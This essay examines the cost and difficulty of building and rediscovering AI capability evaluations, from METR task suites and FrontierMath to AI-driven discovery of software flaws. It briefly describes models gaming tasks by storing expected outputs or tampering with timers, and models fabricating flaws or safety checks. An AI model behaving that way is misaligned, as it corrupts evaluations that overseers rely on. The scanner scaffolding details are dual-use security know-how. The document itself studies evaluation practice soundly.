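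The other argument is that outsiders can't freely train a closed model, so a developer may reasonably consider only what they could do with prompts and scaffolds. This no longer holds if someone steals the weights, a risk METR cited in 2024 as a reason to add a safety margin to test results. Another developer could also build an equally capable model and train it further.

System cards now give more detail about which version of a model produced a score. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reviewed earlier disclosures and found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards, and that many results were too vague to guide policy. OpenAI now reports both scores for some of Astra's tests. But its general statement that it used scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" doesn't show how much effort went into a particular test,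 or whether the score was still rising with more effort when OpenAI stopped.

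## Expert-built task sets

An evaluator needs a good test to tell whether a prompt, scaffold or fine-tuning recipe has helped. Running a finished test can be cheap (the estimate for 70 cyber tasks was $3,500), but building the task set costs far more. It involves writing the problems, setting up the environments the model works in, deciding how to score the results, and finding skilled people to do the same tasks for comparison. Much of this work takes specialists.

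### From an idea to a working task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the task suite behind METR's time horizons. One task gives the solver a program that tests trading strategies on past data. The solver has to make it run 30 times as fast on a graphics processor without losing any features, which takes a skilled person about eight hours.

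An expert-built task starts with a reason for including it. METR wanted tasks that draw on the skills of software engineers and researchers. Evaluators who worry about misuse need a more specific reason. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes risk modelling, in which staff work out the steps from an ability to real harm and design tests around them. Few outsiders could repeat this in detail because it often requires highly sensitive information about the paths to harm and the people who might follow them. The risk model also affects how many tasks the set needs. AISI found that an AI model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

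Next, a specialist writes the task. The trading task needs someone who knows graphics processors well enough to judge that a thirtyfold gain is possible but not easy. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, which draws on AISI's experience writing hundreds of open-ended questions, reports that question writers often slipped into writing exam questions instead of the questions a real user would ask. A question meant to imitate a beginner, for example, might need to include a beginner's misconceptions. Questions also have to be new, because a model may have memorised anything already on the web.

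Building the environment takes more ordinary engineering. The trading task needs a computer with a graphics processor, the slow program, some sample data and the right version of every piece of software. These set-ups break, which delays evaluations. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs in one evaluation should take about a day, but staff often have to restart because the infrastructure has failed or a task needs fixing, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

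A program can score the trading task by running the old and new versions on data that the solver hasn't seen, checking that the outputs match and comparing their running times. Written answers are harder to score. For each question, AISI's experts write a marking scheme that describes correct, partly correct and wrong answers, and a language model applies it. The scheme has to fit the question, so if it requires two items from a list of five, the question must ask for two.

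AISI then checks the automatic grader against human experts, typically people with doctorates in the subject. It measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between the graders, and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. AISI's finished question sets typically reach 0.75 to 0.90. A grader that works well on one model's answers may do badly on another's, so experts typically grade 50 more answers per question set for each new system. An outsider who copied the questions and marking schemes would still need those experts whenever a new model came out.

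The author also has to look for shortcuts. In the trading task, a solver might store the expected outputs for the sample data or tamper with the timer. METR uses language models and keywords to search finished runs for such tricks, and several people then review the suspicious runs.

Some permitted shortcuts let a model skip the work a task was meant to test. FrontierMath lets models search the web, since its problems aren't public and mathematicians look things up too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

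Review comes last, and the task often goes back to its author afterward. AISI typically runs two or three rounds in which people or AI systems answer the questions and staff revise them. If graders struggle to mark the answers, the marking scheme is probably unclear. In the first version of its task guide, METR reserved its highest quality rating for tasks that staff had vetted by hand, a process that included a person completing the whole task. For the trading program, completing the task takes another specialist a full working day.

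### Human baselines

METR times its tasks by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 4, 6 and 9 hours, the length is the cube root of 4 × 6 × 9, or 6 hours.

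The lengths then go into a formula for the chance that a model succeeds:

p = σ(β (log h − log t)),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. METR fits h and β to the model's results.

Only the ratio of h to t matters, so doubling every human time would double every model's horizon. The choice of people to time can therefore change the headline result for the same model. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer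 with little background two hours.

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. 249 of the attempts were at tasks that take 30 seconds or less, so nearly all the hours must have gone into the other 558, at about 4.5 hours each. Those 558 were at tasks from two collections, HCAST (varied software tasks of one minute to 30 hours) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks of eight hours). Only 286 of them succeeded, so each usable completion time took almost nine hours of skilled work to collect. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no human attempts to use and used researchers' estimates instead.

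Long tasks are the hardest to time. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of those 31. The earlier suite had 14 tasks that long, six of them with measured times. The strongest models' time horizons depend most on the long tasks, whose lengths are mostly estimates.

Estimated task times can distort a trend. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' guesses of how long each repair would take someone who knows the software. Using those guesses, Kwa and colleagues found time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own suite for models from 2024. They suspect the guesses are too low for the easier repairs, at least as estimates of how long contractors would take. That would shorten the horizons of weaker models more than those of stronger ones and make progress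 look faster.

Payment schemes can also encourage bad answers. AISI tried paying a fixed fee per answer plus a bonus for each correct one. When a question looked too hard, some people typed a short wrong answer and collected the fee. For large experiments, AISI staff now ask colleagues how they would get the money without doing the work.

Even a clean human baseline can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI held a competition in which teams of people attempted a small sample of FrontierMath problems. Its article *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19%, while all the teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, above the average team but below the combined teams. The article suggests that the most informative human figure is somewhere between 30% and 50%.

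### What a task set costs

Suppose an institute is budgeting for 30 tasks that each take a skilled person two working days to complete. Each task takes 40 hours to write, and three people attempt it for 16 hours each.

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | 30 × 40 | 1,200 |
| Human baselines | 30 × 3 × 16 | 1,440 |
| Total | | 2,640 |

At $150 an hour, the total comes to $396,000. METR's 2,529 hours of human attempts would cost about $379,000 at the same rate, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

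The budget assumes that everyone succeeds. If people failed as often as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, the institute would need almost six attempts per task to get three usable times. The baselines would then take about 2,800 hours, and the whole set would cost about $600,000. That estimate leaves out risk modelling, quality review, and any tasks the institute has to throw away.

Even the less labour-intensive version takes more than 20 times the two to three engineer-weeks that METR spent tuning scaffolds for two models. It also needs many people, because nobody can give a fair time for a task they wrote or have already tried. If each person attempts three tasks, 90 attempts require 30 specialists, each available for six working days.

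Longer tasks cost more. At the same hourly rate, three attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network of 32 steps, would cost $9,000 if each took the estimated 20 hours. A month-long task would need three people for a month each. The institute also cannot make a long task by joining short ones, because METR wants each task to be one coherent piece of work. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

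Long tasks improve the measurement. The upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite and 2.3 times the estimate with the new one.

Some task sets need rarer specialists than METR's. Epoch added Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025. According to 量子位's Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of it. Each spent up to several weeks on a small research project in their own field and condensed the result into one question whose answer a computer can check. At two weeks each, the 50 problems would have taken 100 weeks of work, and very few people could have written any one of them.

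### Experts make mistakes

Tasks written by paid experts can still contain errors. According to 量子位, OpenAI noticed more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected, and Epoch then began an independent audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch eventually corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 (42% in total), according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven.

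Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes some earlier repairs. For one Tier 4 problem, the scoring software had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models. Another Tier 4 problem had an error in its statement. One of the public sample problems also had a faulty statement, and several models had correctly solved it as written rather than as its author intended.

Errors like these make scores understate ability. Nineteen of the 50 Tier 4 problems were faulty. If a faulty problem never gave credit for a correct solution, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 31 out of 50, or 62%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that every model scored higher on the corrected version but that the models ranked in a similar order. Ndzomga's work on rankings would predict this pattern.

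METR found a similar amount to fix in its own suite. Between the two versions, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53, or 40% in all. Some of the updates only changed a time estimate. METR generally made these changes because a task's description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors.

Keeping a test private can make its errors harder to find, because fewer people try the tasks and complain. OpenAI was well placed to notice FrontierMath's errors because it had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. An outsider who builds a private set will probably make mistakes at a similar rate and have fewer people to catch them. Screening by AI models should help, since a first check now costs little and experts can spend their time on the doubtful cases.

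### Building an equivalent test

Rediscovering a task set means building another one that measures the same thing. This is much harder to do and to check than copying the files, which takes minutes.

Some of METR's results changed a lot when it updated its task suite, even though it used the same method on the same models. The January suite kept 155 of the old tasks, which make up about two-thirds of the new total.

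| Model | Time horizon, old suite (minutes) | Time horizon, new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR had also switched evaluation software, but it attributes only a small share of the changes to that. It thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days with the old suite to 131 days with the new one.

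An outsider who started with no tasks in common should expect larger differences. But the new estimates mostly fall within the wide error bars of the old ones, and the order of the models stayed the same. A rebuilt task set may therefore rank models correctly but give the wrong number of minutes.

She could correct part of the error without hiring anyone. METR has published horizons for publicly available models, so she can run those models on her own tasks, using her guessed task lengths, and compare the results. Suppose she measures horizons of 30, 60 and 107 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5. METR's figures are about twice as long for all three, so her guesses are probably about half the times METR would measure. Doubling her guesses puts her results on METR's scale, using METR's baselines in place of her own.

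This only works if the ratios agree. If her results were 30, 100 and 400 minutes, no single correction would fit, and her tasks would probably be testing a different mix of skills. This method also needs old models that are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. She also can't calibrate this way if nobody has published a result on the ability she wants to measure.

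Matching the numbers also doesn't prove that two task sets test the same ability. Today's models could score similarly on two cyber sets, one that tests finding flaws and another that tests moving through a network, but the next model might improve at only one. To choose the right tasks, an outsider needs a risk model as well as a scale.

### Contamination

A task set can lose its value through contamination, even if no rival copies it. Private tasks may leak into training data through the companies that run the models. When METR tests an open-weight model, it looks for a hosting company that keeps no data, because its private tasks would otherwise be stored on someone else's servers.

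Funding can create the same risk. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. A model that had trained on the problems OpenAI held should do better on those than on the rest, so comparing its scores on the two sets is a simple check.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't, the opposite of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 20 Tier 4 problems held back, each one changes the score on that set by five percentage points, so the comparison could miss a modest effect from contamination.

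A test that uses public material can be contaminated without a leak. ExploitBench uses known software flaws, which people write about online. OpenAI worried that its models had seen such material in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

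The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop isn't a clean measure of contamination. The new test is still more useful. On the original, Astra is moderately ahead of Sol and has no room to improve, while on the new one it succeeds about seven times as often as Sol. New software flaws keep appearing, so an evaluator can refresh this kind of test without inventing every problem. The new version will also become outdated once later models train on data from the summer of 2026.

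### Saturation and FrontierMath Tier 4

Saturation is harder to prevent. Even a private, uncontaminated test stops being useful once the best models solve nearly everything in it, as happened to FrontierMath Tier 4 within 14 months.

When Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of it. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems might remain unsolved by AI for several years. When Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025, all the models together had solved three of its problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't properly justified. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

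| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The GPT-5 Pro figure comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which also reports that a second run of the model got the same score by solving a partly different set of problems. Astra's result comes from OpenAI itself. The corrected version has 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% means 40 of the 41 private ones.

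The change of version explains part of the rise. If only 62% of the original problems could give credit for a correct solution, dividing the old scores by 0.62 roughly estimates how the models did on the sound problems. This raises the launch score to about 8% and GPT-5.4 Pro's to about 61%. Much of the jump from 38% to 88% therefore comes from the repairs, but the rise from 8% to 97.6% is still very large.

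Epoch also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, after seeing more models reach it. Some of the increase after that date reflects the larger inference budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that inference budget can matter a good deal on FrontierMath.

By September, AI models had solved every problem in the set at least once, and Epoch declared the set saturated. Astra had solved the last remaining problem. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own. That similarity makes it less likely that a flaw in the problem explains the result.

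A saturated test can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. On Tier 4, even a model twice as good at mathematics as Astra could solve at most one more problem. The set still has some value for measuring progress in weaker and cheaper models.

METR's current suite is reaching its limit too. In the first version of its task guide, METR thought its early suite was fairly unlikely to saturate prematurely, because some tasks took experienced people a week. It now measures time horizons with a different suite, and when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. METR is working on longer tasks, which will need more expert time to write and far more to baseline.

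Another option is to use problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. Nobody has to invent the problems, write an answer key or pay for human baselines. The scarce contribution was Bloom's judgement in picking the 68 from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty. At a budget of $300 per problem, testing a model costs at most about $20,000.

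Such a test is easy to copy, because the questions are public and anyone can check a proof in Lean. But the problems are too hard for the test to distinguish between most of today's models. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. The test will also have fewer usable problems as people or AI systems solve them, since later models may train on the published proofs.

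## Finding a result unaided and confirming it once published

Undiscovered security flaws in real software, like the open Erdős problems, can test a model on answers it can't have memorised. Anthropic turned to such flaws in early 2026 because Claude Mythos Preview had nearly saturated its existing cyber benchmarks. It announced the results on 7 April and gave only selected partners access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

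Anthropic also described a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. Within days, other companies were trying to find the same flaws with models that anyone could buy or download. Their tests differed most in how much of the answer the models received, which makes them a natural experiment in rediscovery.

### How Anthropic found the flaws

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple scaffold. It put a piece of software and its source code on an isolated computer, started Claude Code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. Claude first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate agents then examined different files, starting with the highest-rated, and could run the software to test their suspicions. A final agent read each report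 and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention.

Most of the outside tests used two of these flaws. One had been in FreeBSD, a free operating system, for 17 years. It was a common mistake, in which a program copies data into a space too small to hold it. The other had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It came from small errors that do harm only in combination, and spotting it takes careful reasoning about arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward and the OpenBSD one quite subtle.

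The researchers mostly looked for errors in how programs use memory, partly because these are easy to confirm. A standard tool monitors the program as it runs and reports the error if it happens. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox 112 reports of such errors, made with the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real.

### Search cost and checking cost

Anthropic ran its scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that the smaller figure only makes sense "with full hindsight", because nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. Dividing one by the other gives

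20,000 / 50 = 400

so finding this flaw cost on the order of 400 times as much as repeating the successful run would.

The cost of finding a flaw depends on how often a run succeeds. At $20 a run and one success in a thousand, the flaw costs $20,000 to find. Someone who has read the announcement will succeed much more often, because she knows which system contains the flaw and which feature it affects, so she can send every run to the right file. She also knows the flaw exists, so she won't give up after a few failures. If one in five of her runs succeeds, at $50 each, she would expect to pay $250, an eightieth of Anthropic's bill.

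The ratio of 400 applies to someone looking for this particular flaw. Anthropic's thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were forty, the average finding cost about $500, ten times the price of the successful run. A criminal or maintainer looking for any serious flaw faces a search cost closer to $500, although Anthropic considered the 27-year-old flaw the most critical one it found.

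These figures leave out the people who review the models' findings. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects by late May. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 and upheld 1,726, or 91%. The firms probably didn't get a random selection, so the rate for the remaining 21,119 could be much lower. Anthropic blames the backlog on a shortage of reviewers.

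Reviewers also disagreed with some of the model's severity ratings. Carlini and colleagues report that contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. But Help Net Security found that the final rating differed from the model's for 14 of 27 flaws that later received public identifiers, and the model's rating was too high for 13 of those. Severity depends partly on how people install and use the software, which is hard to work out from the code, so even a correct finding can take a maintainer time to assess.

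### How much of the answer the models received

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, first test | The flawed function, with background and hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Explained fully by 1 of 8 models and partly by another |
| Semgrep, function test | The flawed function | Right function and kind of flaw from three leading closed models | Explained fully by Claude Opus 4.6 in 1 of 8 runs |
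| Vidoc | The flawed file, which an agent split into parts | Found by both models, 3 of 3 runs each | Found by Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, by GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep, file test | The whole flawed file | No fully correct answer in 40 runs | No fully correct answer in 40 runs |
| Anthropic | The whole project | Found | Found after about 1,000 runs |

AISLE is a company that finds and fixes software flaws with AI. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, published the first test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave each model the function containing the flaw and some background on where the function's data came from, and asked for an assessment in a single reply, without tools. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

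For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also included a hint about the kind of arithmetic to consider. Only GPT-OSS-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, explained the whole problem. Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, called the code robust.

The eight successes on FreeBSD are weak evidence that the models can identify flaws unless the same models can also recognise sound code, because models that reported a flaw in any code would also score eight out of eight. A reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired function. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b called it safe every time, Qwen3 32B twice, and Codestral once. The other three models reported a flaw in every run and invented reasons for it.

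False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. Suppose one function in a thousand is flawed, and a model catches every flaw but also flags a third of the sound functions, as Qwen3 32B did in its three runs on the repaired code. A scan of a thousand functions would raise one true alarm and about 333 false ones, so only 0.3% of its reports would be right. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since a freshly repaired function looks a lot like a flawed one. Fort accepts that a model this unreliable would overwhelm maintainers with false reports unless the software around it caught the errors.

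*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code-scanning company Semgrep, describes a harder test, in which five models received the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs per flaw, and none of the 80 runs gave a fully correct answer. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but only after reporting something else. It missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. The models did better when given only the flawed function, though none reliably gave the correct main finding.

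Semgrep gave full marks on FreeBSD only if a model stated the exact limit or the size of the overflow. In the function test, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 named the right function and described a related mechanism in all eight runs, but got only partial credit. Vidoc required only that a model identify the same underlying cause for its highest grade, so the two companies' results aren't directly comparable.

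Eight failures also can't show that a model is incapable. If a model succeeds with probability p per run, the chance that it fails eight times in a row is (1 − p)⁸, which is above 5% for any p below about 0.31. A model that finds the flaw in three runs out of ten would still miss it all eight times about 6% of the time. Anthropic used a thousand runs, although it spread them over many files.

Vidoc Security, another company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, gave its models the file but added a scaffold. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports tests of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. In a planning step, the model divided the file into parts. A separate agent then examined each part and could look at the rest of the project to check possible flaws. The FreeBSD file was split into 42 parts, and Vidoc says its staff didn't choose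 the divisions by hand.

Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a library that checks security certificates, in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in every run, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models had only partial success with two other flaws, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. In the best wolfSSL run, the model identified the right place and a missing check, but misidentified the check's purpose.

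Opus 4.6 therefore found the OpenBSD flaw in three of Vidoc's runs out of three and in none of Semgrep's eight. If the two set-ups had been equally good, the probability that all three successes in eleven runs would fall to Vidoc is

1 / C(11, 3) = 1 / 165 ≈ 0.006

so luck is an unlikely explanation. Splitting the file probably made much of the difference, because each part of a long file got its own agent. This is an ordinary scaffolding method, and it doesn't require knowing where the flaw is.

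Vidoc did need to know which file to examine. Each scan cost less than $30, about the same as Anthropic's successful run. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has roughly 35,000 files, so scanning them all at $30 each would cost about $1 million. The real cost would be lower, since many files are short and a first pass could discard the unpromising ones. Vidoc reported whether the known flaw appeared but didn't count false alarms from the other parts of the file, so its results don't show how much review a full search would require.

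Confirming a published flaw is easy partly because the checker already knows that the flaw exists. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", describes a benchmark built from nine flaws that Mythos had found. Several models can identify all nine when told where to look and what to look for. The benchmark is meant to measure how often models find them without that help.

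### AISLE's argument that the system matters more than the model

In his first article, Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He uses "the system" to mean the software that selects where to look, gives a model the right code and separates real findings from false ones, along with the experts who build it.

Fort starts by observing that finding and fixing flaws involves several jobs that need different abilities, and that the best model changes from one job to the next. GPT-OSS-120b solved the OpenBSD flaw but failed a simple exercise in which harmless code looks dangerous, while several weaker models passed it. If no model is best at everything, a company with a good system can choose a suitable model for each job. Cheap models can also read every file, while a user of an expensive model has to guess which files are worth the money. Fort adds that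 Anthropic's scaffold ranks files, runs many agents in parallel and filters their reports, much as AISLE's system does.

The first test couldn't establish this, because AISLE had done the searching by supplying the function. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would do in a full search. He then tried to address this limitation with a scanner called nano-analyzer, which his *System Over Model* describes and AISLE released for free. For every file, a small model writes a short briefing on how untrusted data gets in. A second request prompts a search for flaws, and several rounds of review try to reject false ones. The scanner never runs the code, and its prompts focus on memory errors.

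When Fort gave six models the FreeBSD file, all of them found the flaw in at least one of three runs, and two found it every time. When he gave them the repaired file, five of the six correctly did not report the flaw in any of the three runs. He doesn't claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw.

He also scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of candidate flaws. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated most likely, with help from AI coding assistants, and found some real flaws that nobody had reported. A FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed one. All the computing for the project, including a scan of the OpenBSD kernel, cost under $100.

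This is much better evidence for Fort's claim, since nobody told the scanner where the new flaws were. But the $100 covers only the models. If a specialist spent two hours on each of 35 candidates, at the $150 an hour used earlier for building task sets, the review would cost $10,500. AISLE's assistants presumably reduced this cost, but its staff still needed to know which reports to trust. Most of the hundreds of lower-ranked candidates remain unexamined and could include serious flaws.

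#### Independent attempts

An independent researcher repeated the scan on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that run on an ordinary graphics card. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reports that both missed the flaw at first. Gemma 4 31B described a safety check that didn't exist in the code. GPT-OSS-20b noticed the flaw, but the review rounds gave conflicting results and the scanner dropped it. When the researcher repeated the scan of the flawed file with Gemma, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs. GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 repeated reviews.

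False alarms were the larger problem. Gemma's scan left 30 findings, and the only real defect among them was not the one he was looking for. GPT-OSS-20b's scan left 21 findings that were no better. At Gemma's rate, the full kernel would produce about 21,000 findings. AISLE's scan left only hundreds, so either its model was less prone to false alarms or this part of the kernel produces more of them.

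The researcher then added a stage in which the same model had to show that an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This cut the 30 findings to 5 and the 21 to 4. He had already read the false findings by then, so the new stage may suit this code better than it would suit another project. In its first run, Gemma's scan had missed the known flaw, so he gave that finding to the new stage separately, and it passed all five times. The whole experiment cost about $12. It supports Fort's view that a better system can make a weak model more useful, while showing how much work the system still needs. (The author teaches a paid course on building such systems.)

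Niels Provos added the OpenBSD flaw himself in 1998. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he describes a free scaffold in which an orchestrating agent sends tasks to specialist agents and keeps a journal of what they learn. When he ran it on the old code, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading, but the system couldn't run OpenBSD to confirm it. Provos then confirmed it by manually steering Opus 4.6.

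After Provos improved the scaffold, it found new flaws in other software, including an 18-year-old flaw it found using the open-weight model GLM 5.1. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. A smaller model based on Qwen 3.5 couldn't run the process at all, and Provos concluded that model quality "sets the floor" for what a scaffold can achieve.

#### Evidence that the model matters

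Other tests changed the model but not the scaffold. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), the security company Snyk ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code with the same prompt. Opus found 14 flaws that Sonnet missed, and Sonnet found 2 that Opus missed. In another scaffold, one model found 37 of 56 flaws and another found 1. In a single run, replacing the prompt of Claude Code's built-in security review raised the number of known flaws it found from 83 to 93 out of 105 and cut the cost by about a third.

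Fort's strongest claim is hard to reconcile with these results, but a weaker version is consistent with them. With a capable enough model, a good system can find many flaws that a plain prompt misses. The system won't make every model good at finding flaws, and a better model may still find more when used in the same system.

A later experience with Mythos suggests that the model and the system both contribute. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes submitting radare2, a program for analysing software, to a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. He maintains radare2 mostly by himself, and had already fixed everything he found earlier in the year through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. The scan returned 372 reports, and he spotted no false alarms among them. He credits much of this to Anthropic's private scaffold, which builds the program, runs it and checks each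 finding.

#### AISLE's public record

By June, Fort was making the broader claim, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, that AISLE's system matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws. He supports this with flaws that maintainers had publicly confirmed, counting three each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD. In an April release of OpenSSL, the encryption software, AISLE received credit for five flaws and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had also reported. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* adds that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and Mythos Preview found one.

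These flaws are real, and AISLE found them without Mythos. But the tallies are a poor measure of relative ability because they depend on how long each company searched and how quickly maintainers publish. Over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found by April were still unpatched, so it couldn't disclose them. AISLE had also been working on some of these projects since 2025.

AISLE's system is itself hard to rediscover. Axios reports that it combines other companies' models with open-weight ones that AISLE has fine-tuned on its own security expertise. AISLE's small free scanner is much simpler, and Fort says it would probably miss many of the flaws the full system found in OpenSSL. An outsider can rent similar models but would have to rebuild the rest of the system.

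#### Commercial interests and other objections

Anthropic gains if Mythos looks unique, and it published only the successes it chose. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls them "a highlight reel" and objects that the public doesn't know how often Mythos wrongly reported a flaw. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. That would be a less flattering reason than safety, though both could be true.

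The companies that tested Anthropic's claims also had something to sell. AISLE's business depends on customers believing they don't need Mythos. Semgrep concluded that picking out suspicious code with conventional software first works better, and called this result "not unwelcome to Semgrep". Vidoc ended its article by arguing that security teams need products like its own. AISLE published full transcripts and Semgrep published its benchmark, so readers can check much of this work.

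flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* raises a different objection, that Mythos did not discover the FreeBSD flaw but retrieved the answer from training data that contained a fix from 2007. The earlier fix could well have helped, but Mythos would still have had to identify that FreeBSD's code needed it, which maintainers had missed for 17 years. If the objection is right, it also weakens the case that the outside models found the flaw by reasoning, because they probably trained on much of the same public material.

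### Working exploits

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to attack a system, and writing one can be much harder than spotting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw and wrote a working exploit for it with no human help after the first request. None of the three companies that responded in April reproduced this. Semgrep only tested detection, and Vidoc didn't attempt the exploit. AISLE asked models to describe in words how someone might use the flaw. Fort found some of the answers plausible, but nobody tested them, and none contained the step he considered most creative in Mythos's version.

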